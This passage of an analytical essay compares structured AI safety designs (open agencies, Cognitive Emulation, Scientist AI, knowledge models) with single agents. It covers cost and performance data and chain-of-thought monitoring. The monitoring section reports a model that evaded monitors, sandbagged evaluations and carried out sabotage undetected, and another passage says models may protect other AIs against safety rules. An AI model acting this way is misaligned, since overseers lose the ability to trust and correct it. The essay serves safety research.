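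Suppose two planners give the ministry identical plans that include a filling machine the manufacturer can service over the internet. One planner chose the machine to reduce the number of engineers needed on site, and the other chose it to gain access to the factory. Nobody can tell the planners apart by reading the plans.

Dividing the roles gives some protection here. If the planner can never contact the machine, the planner's motive doesn't matter, and a critic can object to the internet connection without knowing anyone's motive. But the protection is much weaker if a copy of the planner later looks after the machine, and it fails if the harm is already in the plan, perhaps in a dosage calculation that no critic can follow. The commenter is right about these cases, where people would need to examine the planner or find an independent way to check the calculation.

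### Cognitive Emulation

Developers could also try to build the reasoning itself from pieces that people understand. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, proposes this. If a system played chess well, Conjecture wanted it to do so for the same reasons a person does.

Conjecture uses "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing why. Its developers would build a system from simpler parts that they understand, use Magic only where they have to, and keep track of where it is. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which protects programmers from certain memory errors by default. A programmer who gives up that protection has to mark the code as "unsafe", so others know where to look for those errors.

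Conjecture wants people to understand the system itself, and is not trying to copy the brain's neurons. A part can run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it does what the human thought process would do and has no hidden side effects. A simulation of someone's brain would still be a black box, even if people trusted it because they trusted the person.

Conjecture also wants to keep each system's abilities within the human range. As a test, replacing the humans in any organisation with these systems should not change much about how the organisation behaves. Existing laws and management methods might then still work, since they were designed for workers with roughly human abilities. Conjecture contrasts this with GPT-3, whose users were still discovering new abilities long after its release.

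Human intuition is a problem for the proposal because, as Conjecture admits, much of it is also Magic. A chess master often sees a good move before she can explain it. A system that plays for the same reasons would need an equally opaque component to supply most of its skill, or would have to do without one and play worse.

Limiting each system to human ability also does not limit what a group of them can do. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, expected many human-like models working in parallel or in quick succession to produce superhuman results. The Hugging Face incident showed that a large group of agents can do things that a single agent probably could not, so people would have to understand the group as well as its members.

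Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Without those details, the proposal was hard to assess. A commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* complained that it was disconnected from other safety work and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another liked that it was so different, since nobody knew how to solve the problem.

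A more practical summary on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* page recommends training language models for specific, predictable tasks, building systems component by component, and using the models sparingly to automate real workflows. This looks a lot like Comprehensive AI Services, but the 2023 proposal credits similar ideas to the researchers Chris Olah, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, the organisations Ought and MIRI, and unnamed others. It never mentions Drexler, so there is no evidence that Conjecture got the idea from him.

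### Safety-first architectures for language agents

At the end of March 2023, a program called AutoGPT made language agents popular. It runs a language model in a loop where the model makes a plan, takes a step, reads the result and writes its own next prompt. The program passes text from one step to the next, so a user could in principle stop it, read its notes, correct a mistake and let it continue.

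Later designs could make much more use of readable plans and reasoning. In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, a developer called these designs safety-first cognitive architectures and traced them to Drexler, crediting him with the early arguments for their safety and with the open agency model. The developer put Dalrymple's plan and Cognitive Emulation in the same family, a grouping that shows only that the designs are similar.

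The developer proposed to divide a system in three ways. The first is to divide agency, as in the open agency model.

Dividing cognition means handling memory, perception and reasoning in separate modules. The memory can then be an ordinary database that people can read and correct. It can also hold information about human values, which the system compares with each action it is considering.

Finally, developers can divide a line of thought into small questions and have a separate run of the model answer each one. Suppose the ministry's cost estimate depends on 40 small answers, each with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is

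1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55 per cent. Dividing the work has not removed the errors, but an accountant can find the wrong answer and trace its effect on the total, which she could not do if the model had returned only the total. She still cannot see why the model got that answer wrong, since each small answer comes from the same opaque network.

The developer compared using such a system to running a company in which the staff record every instruction, message and piece of work in one project-management tool that the boss can read and edit. AutoGPT fell well short of this. The model wrote the main plan in a single run without explaining it, and the developer doubted that an explanation would be reliable. Users of some agents could ask to approve every action, but they could not approve what happened within a single run of the model.

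These architectures therefore make plans and memory readable, but they make reasoning readable only down to the smallest question. The boss's tool is also less useful if there are a million entries a day, because she will need another AI system to read them.

### Large knowledge models

Drexler's large knowledge models are meant to make an AI system's knowledge traceable. In this design, AI systems read publicly available information and build a separate store of knowledge that other AI systems can consult.

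These systems translate each piece of information into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers that represents its meaning. They attach its sources, compare it with other entries, and record where the sources agree or conflict. They can then add their own conclusions, noting which entries each one depends on. When someone asks a question, a language model looks up the relevant entries instead of relying on its own memory.

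Drexler prefers vectors to sentences because he thinks models lose some meaning whenever they turn it into text and back. A language model's weights also represent meaning as numbers, but nobody can attach a source to a particular fact in them. The entries in a knowledge model are separate objects, so people can add, correct or delete one without retraining anything.

This would help with the ministry's critic, which saved a supplier's false claim about its own safety record. In a knowledge model, the claim would carry a link to the supplier's brochure. If an official discovered that the brochure was unreliable, she could find all the conclusions that depended on it and have the system work them out again.

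But she still would not be able to read the entry. Even if she knew that its list of a thousand numbers came from page 6 of a brochure, she could not tell whether the numbers mean what page 6 says. She would have to ask a model to translate them, and then rely on the translation. People can therefore trace entries in a large knowledge model to their sources, but they still need a model to interpret them.

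Drexler wants the store to record what people claim, who they are and what evidence they have, not to decide what is true. He expects an impartial record to make it obvious, for example, that the science of measuring the Earth's shape is much broader and deeper than the literature claiming that the Earth is flat.

He also expects many competing knowledge models, so that a mistake in one would not mislead everyone. He finds it unsurprising that language models from American, European and Chinese companies answer most factual questions similarly, since they have all learned about the same world. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so knowledge models built by similar AI systems might agree even when they are wrong.

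Drexler's essay does not mention his 2019 report, but it repeats his view that intelligence is a resource and not a creature. It also criticises his earlier emphasis on AI that solves problems and provides services, because such AI does little to help people decide which goals to pursue. He wants knowledge models to help with that.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. This proposal comes closest to combining readable ideas with a powerful opaque system.

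It has two parts. The world model generates theories, in natural or formal language, about what causes what. The inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

The paper has no equations, but the method is standard probability theory. If T is a theory, D is the data and L(T) is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, then

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T))

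A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and less if it is long. For a question X and a possible answer Y, the inference machine approximates

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

which is the average of what all the theories predict, weighted by their probability.

Suppose two theories explain the data about a new vaccine ingredient equally well, but one predicts no harm and the other a 20 per cent chance of harm. An ordinary neural network might settle on the first theory and report no risk. Scientist AI should report a 10 per cent risk, and a ministry that accepts at most 1 per cent would refuse the ingredient.

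Averaging is less cautious than using the credal sets in Dalrymple's plan. If a theory with a probability of one in a thousand predicts certain disaster, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average probability of disaster. The ministry would accept that risk, but it would reject the ingredient if it used a credal set that included the theory. Averaging is more useful for everyday decisions, but it relies on the system assigning the unlikely theory the right probability.

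### What people could read in it

Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable because short theories with separate causes resemble human science. They do not expect the same of the inference machine, a neural network that learns partly from examples that the world model generates. They compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a real stream by intuition. A user could keep asking for more detailed explanations, but the network's first answer would often be more precise than these explanations and impossible to interpret fully.

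This is similar to Drexler's distinction between a proposal and the process behind it. Readers can read the theories, but the number that determines whether the ministry goes ahead comes from the opaque part of the system.

The system is also supposed to distinguish between "someone wrote X" and "X is true". Given the supplier's brochure, it would treat the claim's truth as one possible reason the supplier made it, and the wish to sell machines as another. Drexler's knowledge models record the same distinction but leave more of the judgement to whoever consults them.

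Bengio and colleagues would keep the system from becoming an agent by giving it no memory between questions and training it towards a fixed objective that does not depend on the effects of its answers. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, so that an election forecast, for example, leaves out its own influence on voters.

They also argue that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than one without. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. But this argument is about the theories, and a network that only approximates the right answer could in principle have faults that appear in none of them.

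Users could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened, so the paper recommends legal and security measures too. It also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another AI's action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, which may be difficult if companies keep spending much more on agents.

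Bengio's group cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and earlier work on oracles, but nothing by Drexler. The group may have reached a similar design independently, and none of these texts shows that its design came from the services model.

### The 2026 safety argument

By 2026 the project had moved to LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, and its central component had become the Predictor. A team led by Bengio presented a formal argument for the Predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero announced the paper on 2 July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

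The argument is that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose it needed to err in the same direction on 40 questions. If each error were as random as a coin toss, the chance would be

0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000009

or less than one in a trillion. Real errors are not independent coin tosses, because one misunderstanding can affect all 40 answers. The proof therefore has to assume that dangerous patterns are rare before training begins, along with some further assumptions about how training proceeds. Given these assumptions, the team proves that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor whose use, with a guardrail, would cause more than a set amount of harm.

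This makes safety depend less on anyone reading the system. The team relies on how it represents the data and trains the Predictor. A reader who doubts the assumptions cannot resolve those doubts by looking at a few explanations. The team also says the guarantee does not stop people from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

*AI Safety* (September 2026) describes such a combination. An agent might propose a software patch, the Predictor would forecast its consequences, and separate verification and operational controls would add protection. This division of roles resembles Drexler's, except that the main critic is specially trained to be honest.

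*AI Safety* also suggests that current models may protect other AI systems, even when safety rules forbid it, because they learned by imitating people. The Predictor is supposed to learn about such loyalty without acquiring it. Nobody yet knows whether this will work in a very large model. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

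### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile".

Oversight that relies on reading a model's reasoning is fragile partly because the text may leave out what determined the answer. A researcher can test for this by giving a model the same exam questions twice and adding a hint the second time, such as a note that a professor prefers answer C. If the model switches to C on 100 questions, the note probably caused most of the changes. If its reasoning mentions the note in only 30 of those cases, someone reading the other 70 would probably get the wrong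 explanation.

OpenAI reported a setback for this kind of monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it for most output lengths.

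When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when testers requested it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and therefore thinks the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning.

These results show what Astra can do when someone tells it to hide. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. But if a model gets better at hiding misbehaviour, a low rate of observed misbehaviour becomes weaker evidence that it behaves well. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

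The decline directly affects readable reasoning. It harms readable plans much less, because an official can still see that a plan includes a $5 million contract and refuse to pay for it. But she should trust the planner's stated reasons for the contract less, since a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning can presumably control its explanations too.

OpenAI did not test messages between components, so its results are only indirect evidence about them. A planner that leaves incriminating information out of its reasoning might also leave it out of a note to a critic, and writing the note in English would not help the critic find what was missing.

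Changes in architecture could make reasoning much less readable. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, networks that send their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. The more work a model does this way, the less it needs to write down. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until none of the steps were readable. Kokotajlo, who had argued with Barnett about whether GPT-4 was one agent or many, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

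## Whether structured designs can compete with single agents

If a single agent that plans, decides and acts gives better or cheaper results, a company may not want to pay for the separate planners and critics of a structured design, or wait a week for its managers to choose a plan. Companies may similarly adopt looped transformers because they are efficient, even though people can read less of what these models do.

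The writer Gwern Branwen made the classic version of this objection in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI there only supplies information, and people approve and carry out every action, while an agent AI acts by itself.

### The case for agents

Branwen's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People want results, and advice is only a substitute. A driver would rather be at her destination than have an excellent route to it.
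2. People slow the work down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.
3. People eventually stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, games increasingly turned on human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.
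4. Acting helps a system learn. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.
5. An agent can always choose to do nothing, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

Branwen concludes that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. Laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but they don't remove the competitive pressure behind it.

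The fourth premise is stronger than it may look. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0 and 64 a vaccine spoils. It needs 63 tests if it has to choose them all in advance, but only 6 if it can choose each test after seeing the last result, because each test can then halve the remaining range.

Still, much of the argument doesn't apply to Drexler's services, because they are not tools in Branwen's sense. They include agents that book, buy and build within limits, so a customer can get results from them. They can also learn by acting during training, before developers freeze them for use. Branwen's fifth premise doesn't help to choose between a single agent and an agency, because an agency contains agents too. The one-line summary of the 2019 report that Branwen added to the essay omits these agents, describing the report as a claim that narrow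 tool AI will win economically.

The second and third premises do apply to Drexler, because in an open agency people choose the plans.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the commercial argument that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them. It adds that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. If that is true, developers may get agents even when nobody asks for them.

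In a section of the 2019 report, Drexler claimed that general agents offer no compelling value. He argued that agents and services organise similar functions differently, and that services give people more ways to keep control. He still held this view in 2023, but he expected people to build general agents anyway because of inertia, bragging rights and a habit of imagining AI as humanlike. He did not mention that agents save people time, which is a good reason to build them and the main one Branwen gives.

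He also compares a unitary agent with an *equally capable* agency, but a company has to ask what equal capability would cost. People often merge the questions of whether dividing the work makes the results worse, whether it costs more, and whether human choice takes too long. A divided system could do well on one and badly on another.

### Whether divided systems perform as well

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups of agents on six kinds of task. (Kim is not the Kim who studied correlated errors.) They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. In one arrangement, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In another, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. In a third, the agents debated,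 and a fourth combined a coordinator with some discussion among the agents.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best group | Change with the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Using a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
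| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so the best group raised success in financial analysis from 34.9 per cent to 63.1. Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but results varied widely.

A single agent making a stone wall in Minecraft looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A group given the same task assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting, although only the crafting agent was needed. In financial analysis, by contrast, three agents could study the news, company filings and operations at the same time, and a coordinator then combined their findings.

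These results fit fairly well with Drexler's advice to use agencies for projects that people already divide among teams and unitary agents for quick jobs.

Agents that worked separately, with nobody comparing their answers, made slightly more errors than a single agent, while groups with a coordinator or a debate made about 23 per cent fewer. For example, agents overlooked something they had already established in 8.3 per cent of cases with a coordinator and 11.2 per cent with a debate, against a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent. But groups with a coordinator succeeded about as often overall as single agents (46.3 per cent against 46.6), so the benefit of checking roughly offset the burden of coordinating.

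Groups helped less when the single agent was already good, a result less favourable to Drexler. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45 per cent, though office work is an exception. If this holds, better models will make dividing any given job less worthwhile. The researchers used models from 2025. Their figures for software and the command line come from only 20 tasks per arrangement, so each could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

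They also tried mixing strong and weak models on the web-searching task. Groups with a weak coordinator and strong helpers did better than groups with the roles reversed. This is slight evidence against Drexler's expectation that large models will direct small ones, but he had small specialists in mind, and the small models in this test were weaker generalists.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of group on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The single agent and each group got the same number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) for thinking. The single agent did as well or better on both sets, with models from three families. Groups had an advantage only when the single agent had enough trouble using the information it was given. The researchers suspect that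 many reported gains from groups come from extra computing.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) supports that suspicion, although it describes a success. A lead agent with several helpers did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, the group divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one at a time and failed. But the group also used far more tokens, and on a public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic considers this a good reason to use groups, since they can use more tokens on a problem than one agent can, but it is little evidence that dividing the work makes each token more useful.

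### Whether they cost more

Divided systems usually cost more. Anthropic's single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its groups of agents use about 15 times as many. At the same price per token, a group therefore costs nearly 4 times as much as a single agent. The company recommends groups only for valuable tasks that split into parallel parts, and says most coding is less suitable.

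In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took 7.2 turns of reasoning per task on average, a group with a coordinator took 27.7, and the most elaborate arrangement took 44.3. They fitted a curve to the number of turns T for n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, ten agents would take about 157 turns, 22 times as many as one agent. That is an extrapolation, since the researchers fitted the curve to much smaller groups. They conclude that with a fixed budget, groups of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for its own reasoning.

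*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) gives a higher number. When building web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in a group of about eight, but the group's total kept rising as agents joined.

An open agency could cost even more, because it needs several rival planners and critics. A commenter on Drexler's 2023 post guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times the hardware, but thought companies would pay for this wherever they faced serious consequences for mistakes.

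Suppose a single agent can plan the health ministry's vaccine factory for $20,000 of computing, and an agency costs 15 times as much, or $300,000. The ministry might otherwise overlook the need for flood defences, a mistake worth $30 million. The extra cost is worthwhile if the agency reduces the chance of that mistake by more than

$280,000 / $30,000,000 ≈ 0.0093

or a little under one percentage point. That seems quite achievable for a factory. The same extra cost would be absurd for a shopping list.

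This calculation includes only the losses the buyer bears. If a badly planned factory would poison a river in the next country, the ministry may still choose the cheaper system. Companies have the same incentive whenever others would suffer from their AI system's mistakes, so they will buy too little oversight unless the law makes them pay for the damage.

### Whether human choice is too slow

Dividing the work among agents can make it faster. Anthropic cut the time for complex research by up to 90 per cent, mostly by letting agents search in parallel. Branwen worries about the delay caused by involving people, not by dividing the work.

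Branwen relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and AI makes everything else s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/h.

Suppose the ministry's officials make five decisions during the two-year factory project and spend ten days on each. Those decisions take up 50 of the 730 days, or about 7 per cent, so even if all the other work took no time, the project could be at most about 15 times as fast. Concrete still has to set and regulators still have to inspect the production line, so the project would probably never get fast enough for the ministry to notice this limit.

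Delay would matter a great deal in defending a computer network. If an attack takes three minutes, an official who needs ten minutes to approve each response will be too late. People can instead set the rules in advance, for example by letting the system disconnect any infected machine but not a hospital's whole network. In 2019, Drexler similarly distinguished between taking part in each step of a process, guiding it and monitoring it. He thought people could stop taking part in each step of basic AI research and still guide it, though he warned that automating work with direct effects on the world was riskier.

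The chess example is about quality as well as speed. Human players became a burden because everyone agreed that the goal was to win, and computers were better at winning. The ministry's officials had to decide whether having half the vaccine capacity six months earlier was worth an extra $8 million. A better planner could give them more information about the consequences, but the answer depends on what they want. People therefore have a lasting reason to choose between plans, though less reason to correct the details.

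They may still do it badly. Branwen describes drone operators under so much pressure that they were becoming rubber stamps. An agency with an official like that would take on the disadvantages of human choice but get little of it.

### Whether development has followed Drexler's framework

In January 2026 Drexler wrote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that AI development had kept moving in the direction he had anticipated. He said that systems with many components had become dominant and that organising them had become central. He described so-called agentic workflows as ways to organise work on tasks, without any system pursuing goals of its own.

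Anthropic's research system is a reasonable test case. When a user asks a question, the lead agent makes a plan, saves it, and gives each helper an objective, an answer format and clear limits on the task. The helpers search and report back. If the lead agent decides it doesn't have enough information, it can create more helpers. Finally, another agent adds the citations, and the user gets the report.

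The helpers have bounded tasks, much as Drexler recommends. But a single lead agent plans, delegates and decides when to stop. No other agent proposes a rival plan, no critic reviews the plan before work begins, and no person chooses which plan to follow. The lead agent therefore looks more like the overseer that worried Ngo than like an open agency. This is fairly harmless when the agents only look things up, but the same arrangement could do more harm if a company used it to run a factory.

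None of the arrangements that Kim and colleagues tested let a person make the choice either. Drexler is right that capable AI systems now often have many parts, which gives some support to his 2019 forecast. But it doesn't show that developers separate choosing from acting, and that separation matters most for safety in his later model.

Developers also divide the work for a reason other than safety. If they use groups of agents to get better results, they may drop the groups when a new model does as well alone. A company that wanted independent critics for safety would have to keep them even when the critics no longer improved its scores.

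By the same reasoning, the poor results for groups don't refute Drexler, since nobody in these comparisons measured how much an open agency would cost or how much harm it would prevent. A useful experiment would give the same models a long project with real opportunities for harm. One version would use a single agent with a budget, and the other would use rival planners, separate critics, a human who chooses between plans, and agents that can only carry out their part. Researchers could then compare the results, cost, time and number of harmful actions.

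### If other people build dangerous agents

Even a cheap and effective agency does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous agent. Wei Dai and Ngo both raised this problem in 2019.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* replies that the problem affects every approach to safe AI, so it is hardly an argument against services in particular. If developers know how to build a safe general AI, other people can probably use the same methods to build an unsafe one. This reply seems right when a safe design performs as well as an unsafe one. If the safe design is slower or more expensive, its users may fall behind, and the objection counts more heavily against it.

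Drexler agrees that good behaviour by one group's systems is not enough. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he writes that incompetent, irresponsible or malicious people might "build something nasty", and that "Stable AI safety requires stable defense". In 2023 he expected the main threat to come from such people.

By stable defence he means protection so strong that attacking becomes pointless. Dalrymple's original plan had a related purpose, though as a stopgap. Drexler's version has several steps:

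1. People use agencies to do engineering and planning much faster than they can now.
2. AI systems search for ways to seize power or cause destruction inside isolated simulations, while rival systems look for ways to stop them in advance.
3. Countries use structured transparency to check certain facts about one another. They might filter the questions that inspectors can ask, limit how often they ask, or require several parties to approve access.
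4. They quickly deploy defences that everyone can see are defensive.

Drexler also gives countries a reason to cooperate. He assumes that AI could make total resources a thousand times larger, and that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Suppose two rivals each have half of today's resources, which total 1. If they share the growth equally, each gets 500. If one tries to dominate, it gets 900 if it succeeds and stays at 0.5 if it fails. It should take the gamble only if its chance of success p satisfies

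p × ln 900 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5 > ln 500

which requires p to be above 0.92. Drexler thinks nobody could justifiably be so confident of winning an AI race, and losing one might be much worse than staying where they are.

The numbers depend on what leaders care about. A leader who mainly wants to be stronger than his rival may not be satisfied with 500 if the rival has 500 too. Drexler recognises that abundance doesn't provide security, which is why he also wants defence and verification.

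Drexler asks fairly little of governments at first. Their official policy can stay competitive while analysts study how countries could verify agreements and move towards defence. Leaders would then have a plan ready if events changed their minds. Later, governments would have to open some facilities to inspection, pay for defences and coordinate their use, which he admits may be hard.

He doesn't specify what companies should do, but his plan would require a lot of them. Defenders would need access to the best models at least as early as attackers. Companies would also have to accept inspections and protect the results of the simulated attacks, since a tested plan for destruction would be extremely useful to someone who wanted to carry it out.

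Speed is a serious problem for structured designs. A commenter on the 2023 post doubted that an open agency could decide quickly enough to defeat a hostile AI, and asked whether it could beat a hostile agency even with a head start. Leaving the evaluation to AI systems would save time, but people would give up some of their choice. Preparing defences beforehand is a better answer, because people can take months to approve a vaccine stockpile or more secure software, and these will still work in a crisis that lasts an hour.

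Defenders also don't need to be as efficient as attackers if they have more resources. Even if an agency costs four times as much as a single agent for the same work, a large government can easily outspend a small criminal group by more than that. This advantage disappears if the dangerous agent belongs to another large government, or to the company that makes the best models.

### What Drexler leaves open

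Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who admires Drexler's work and has long recommended it, wrote a 2026 reading guide that lists several gaps in the work. He asks when people would still want agents if they had powerful systems that were not agents. He also asks what to make of the trend towards very large models that only a few companies can afford, and how concentrated economic power might become. His other questions are which effects of AI will come first, how a world with such abundant capabilities might go badly wrong, where people could still change its course, and which technical or policy work would help most. He says Drexler touches on several of these questions, but that readers will find it hard to take away much about them.

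The measurements bear directly on the competition objection because they suggest that people will want single agents for quick jobs with closely connected steps, and perhaps for more jobs as models improve. Stable defence also depends on how many companies can build the best models. If only three can, governments have fewer places to inspect, but each company has more power to refuse.

Cotton-Barratt sees Drexler as trying to change the situation so that it is in powerful people's own interest to push towards good outcomes. That may explain why Drexler says more about what people could build than about who will pay for it. But one commenter on the guide complained that Drexler had ignored such questions when people raised them in the 2019 discussion.
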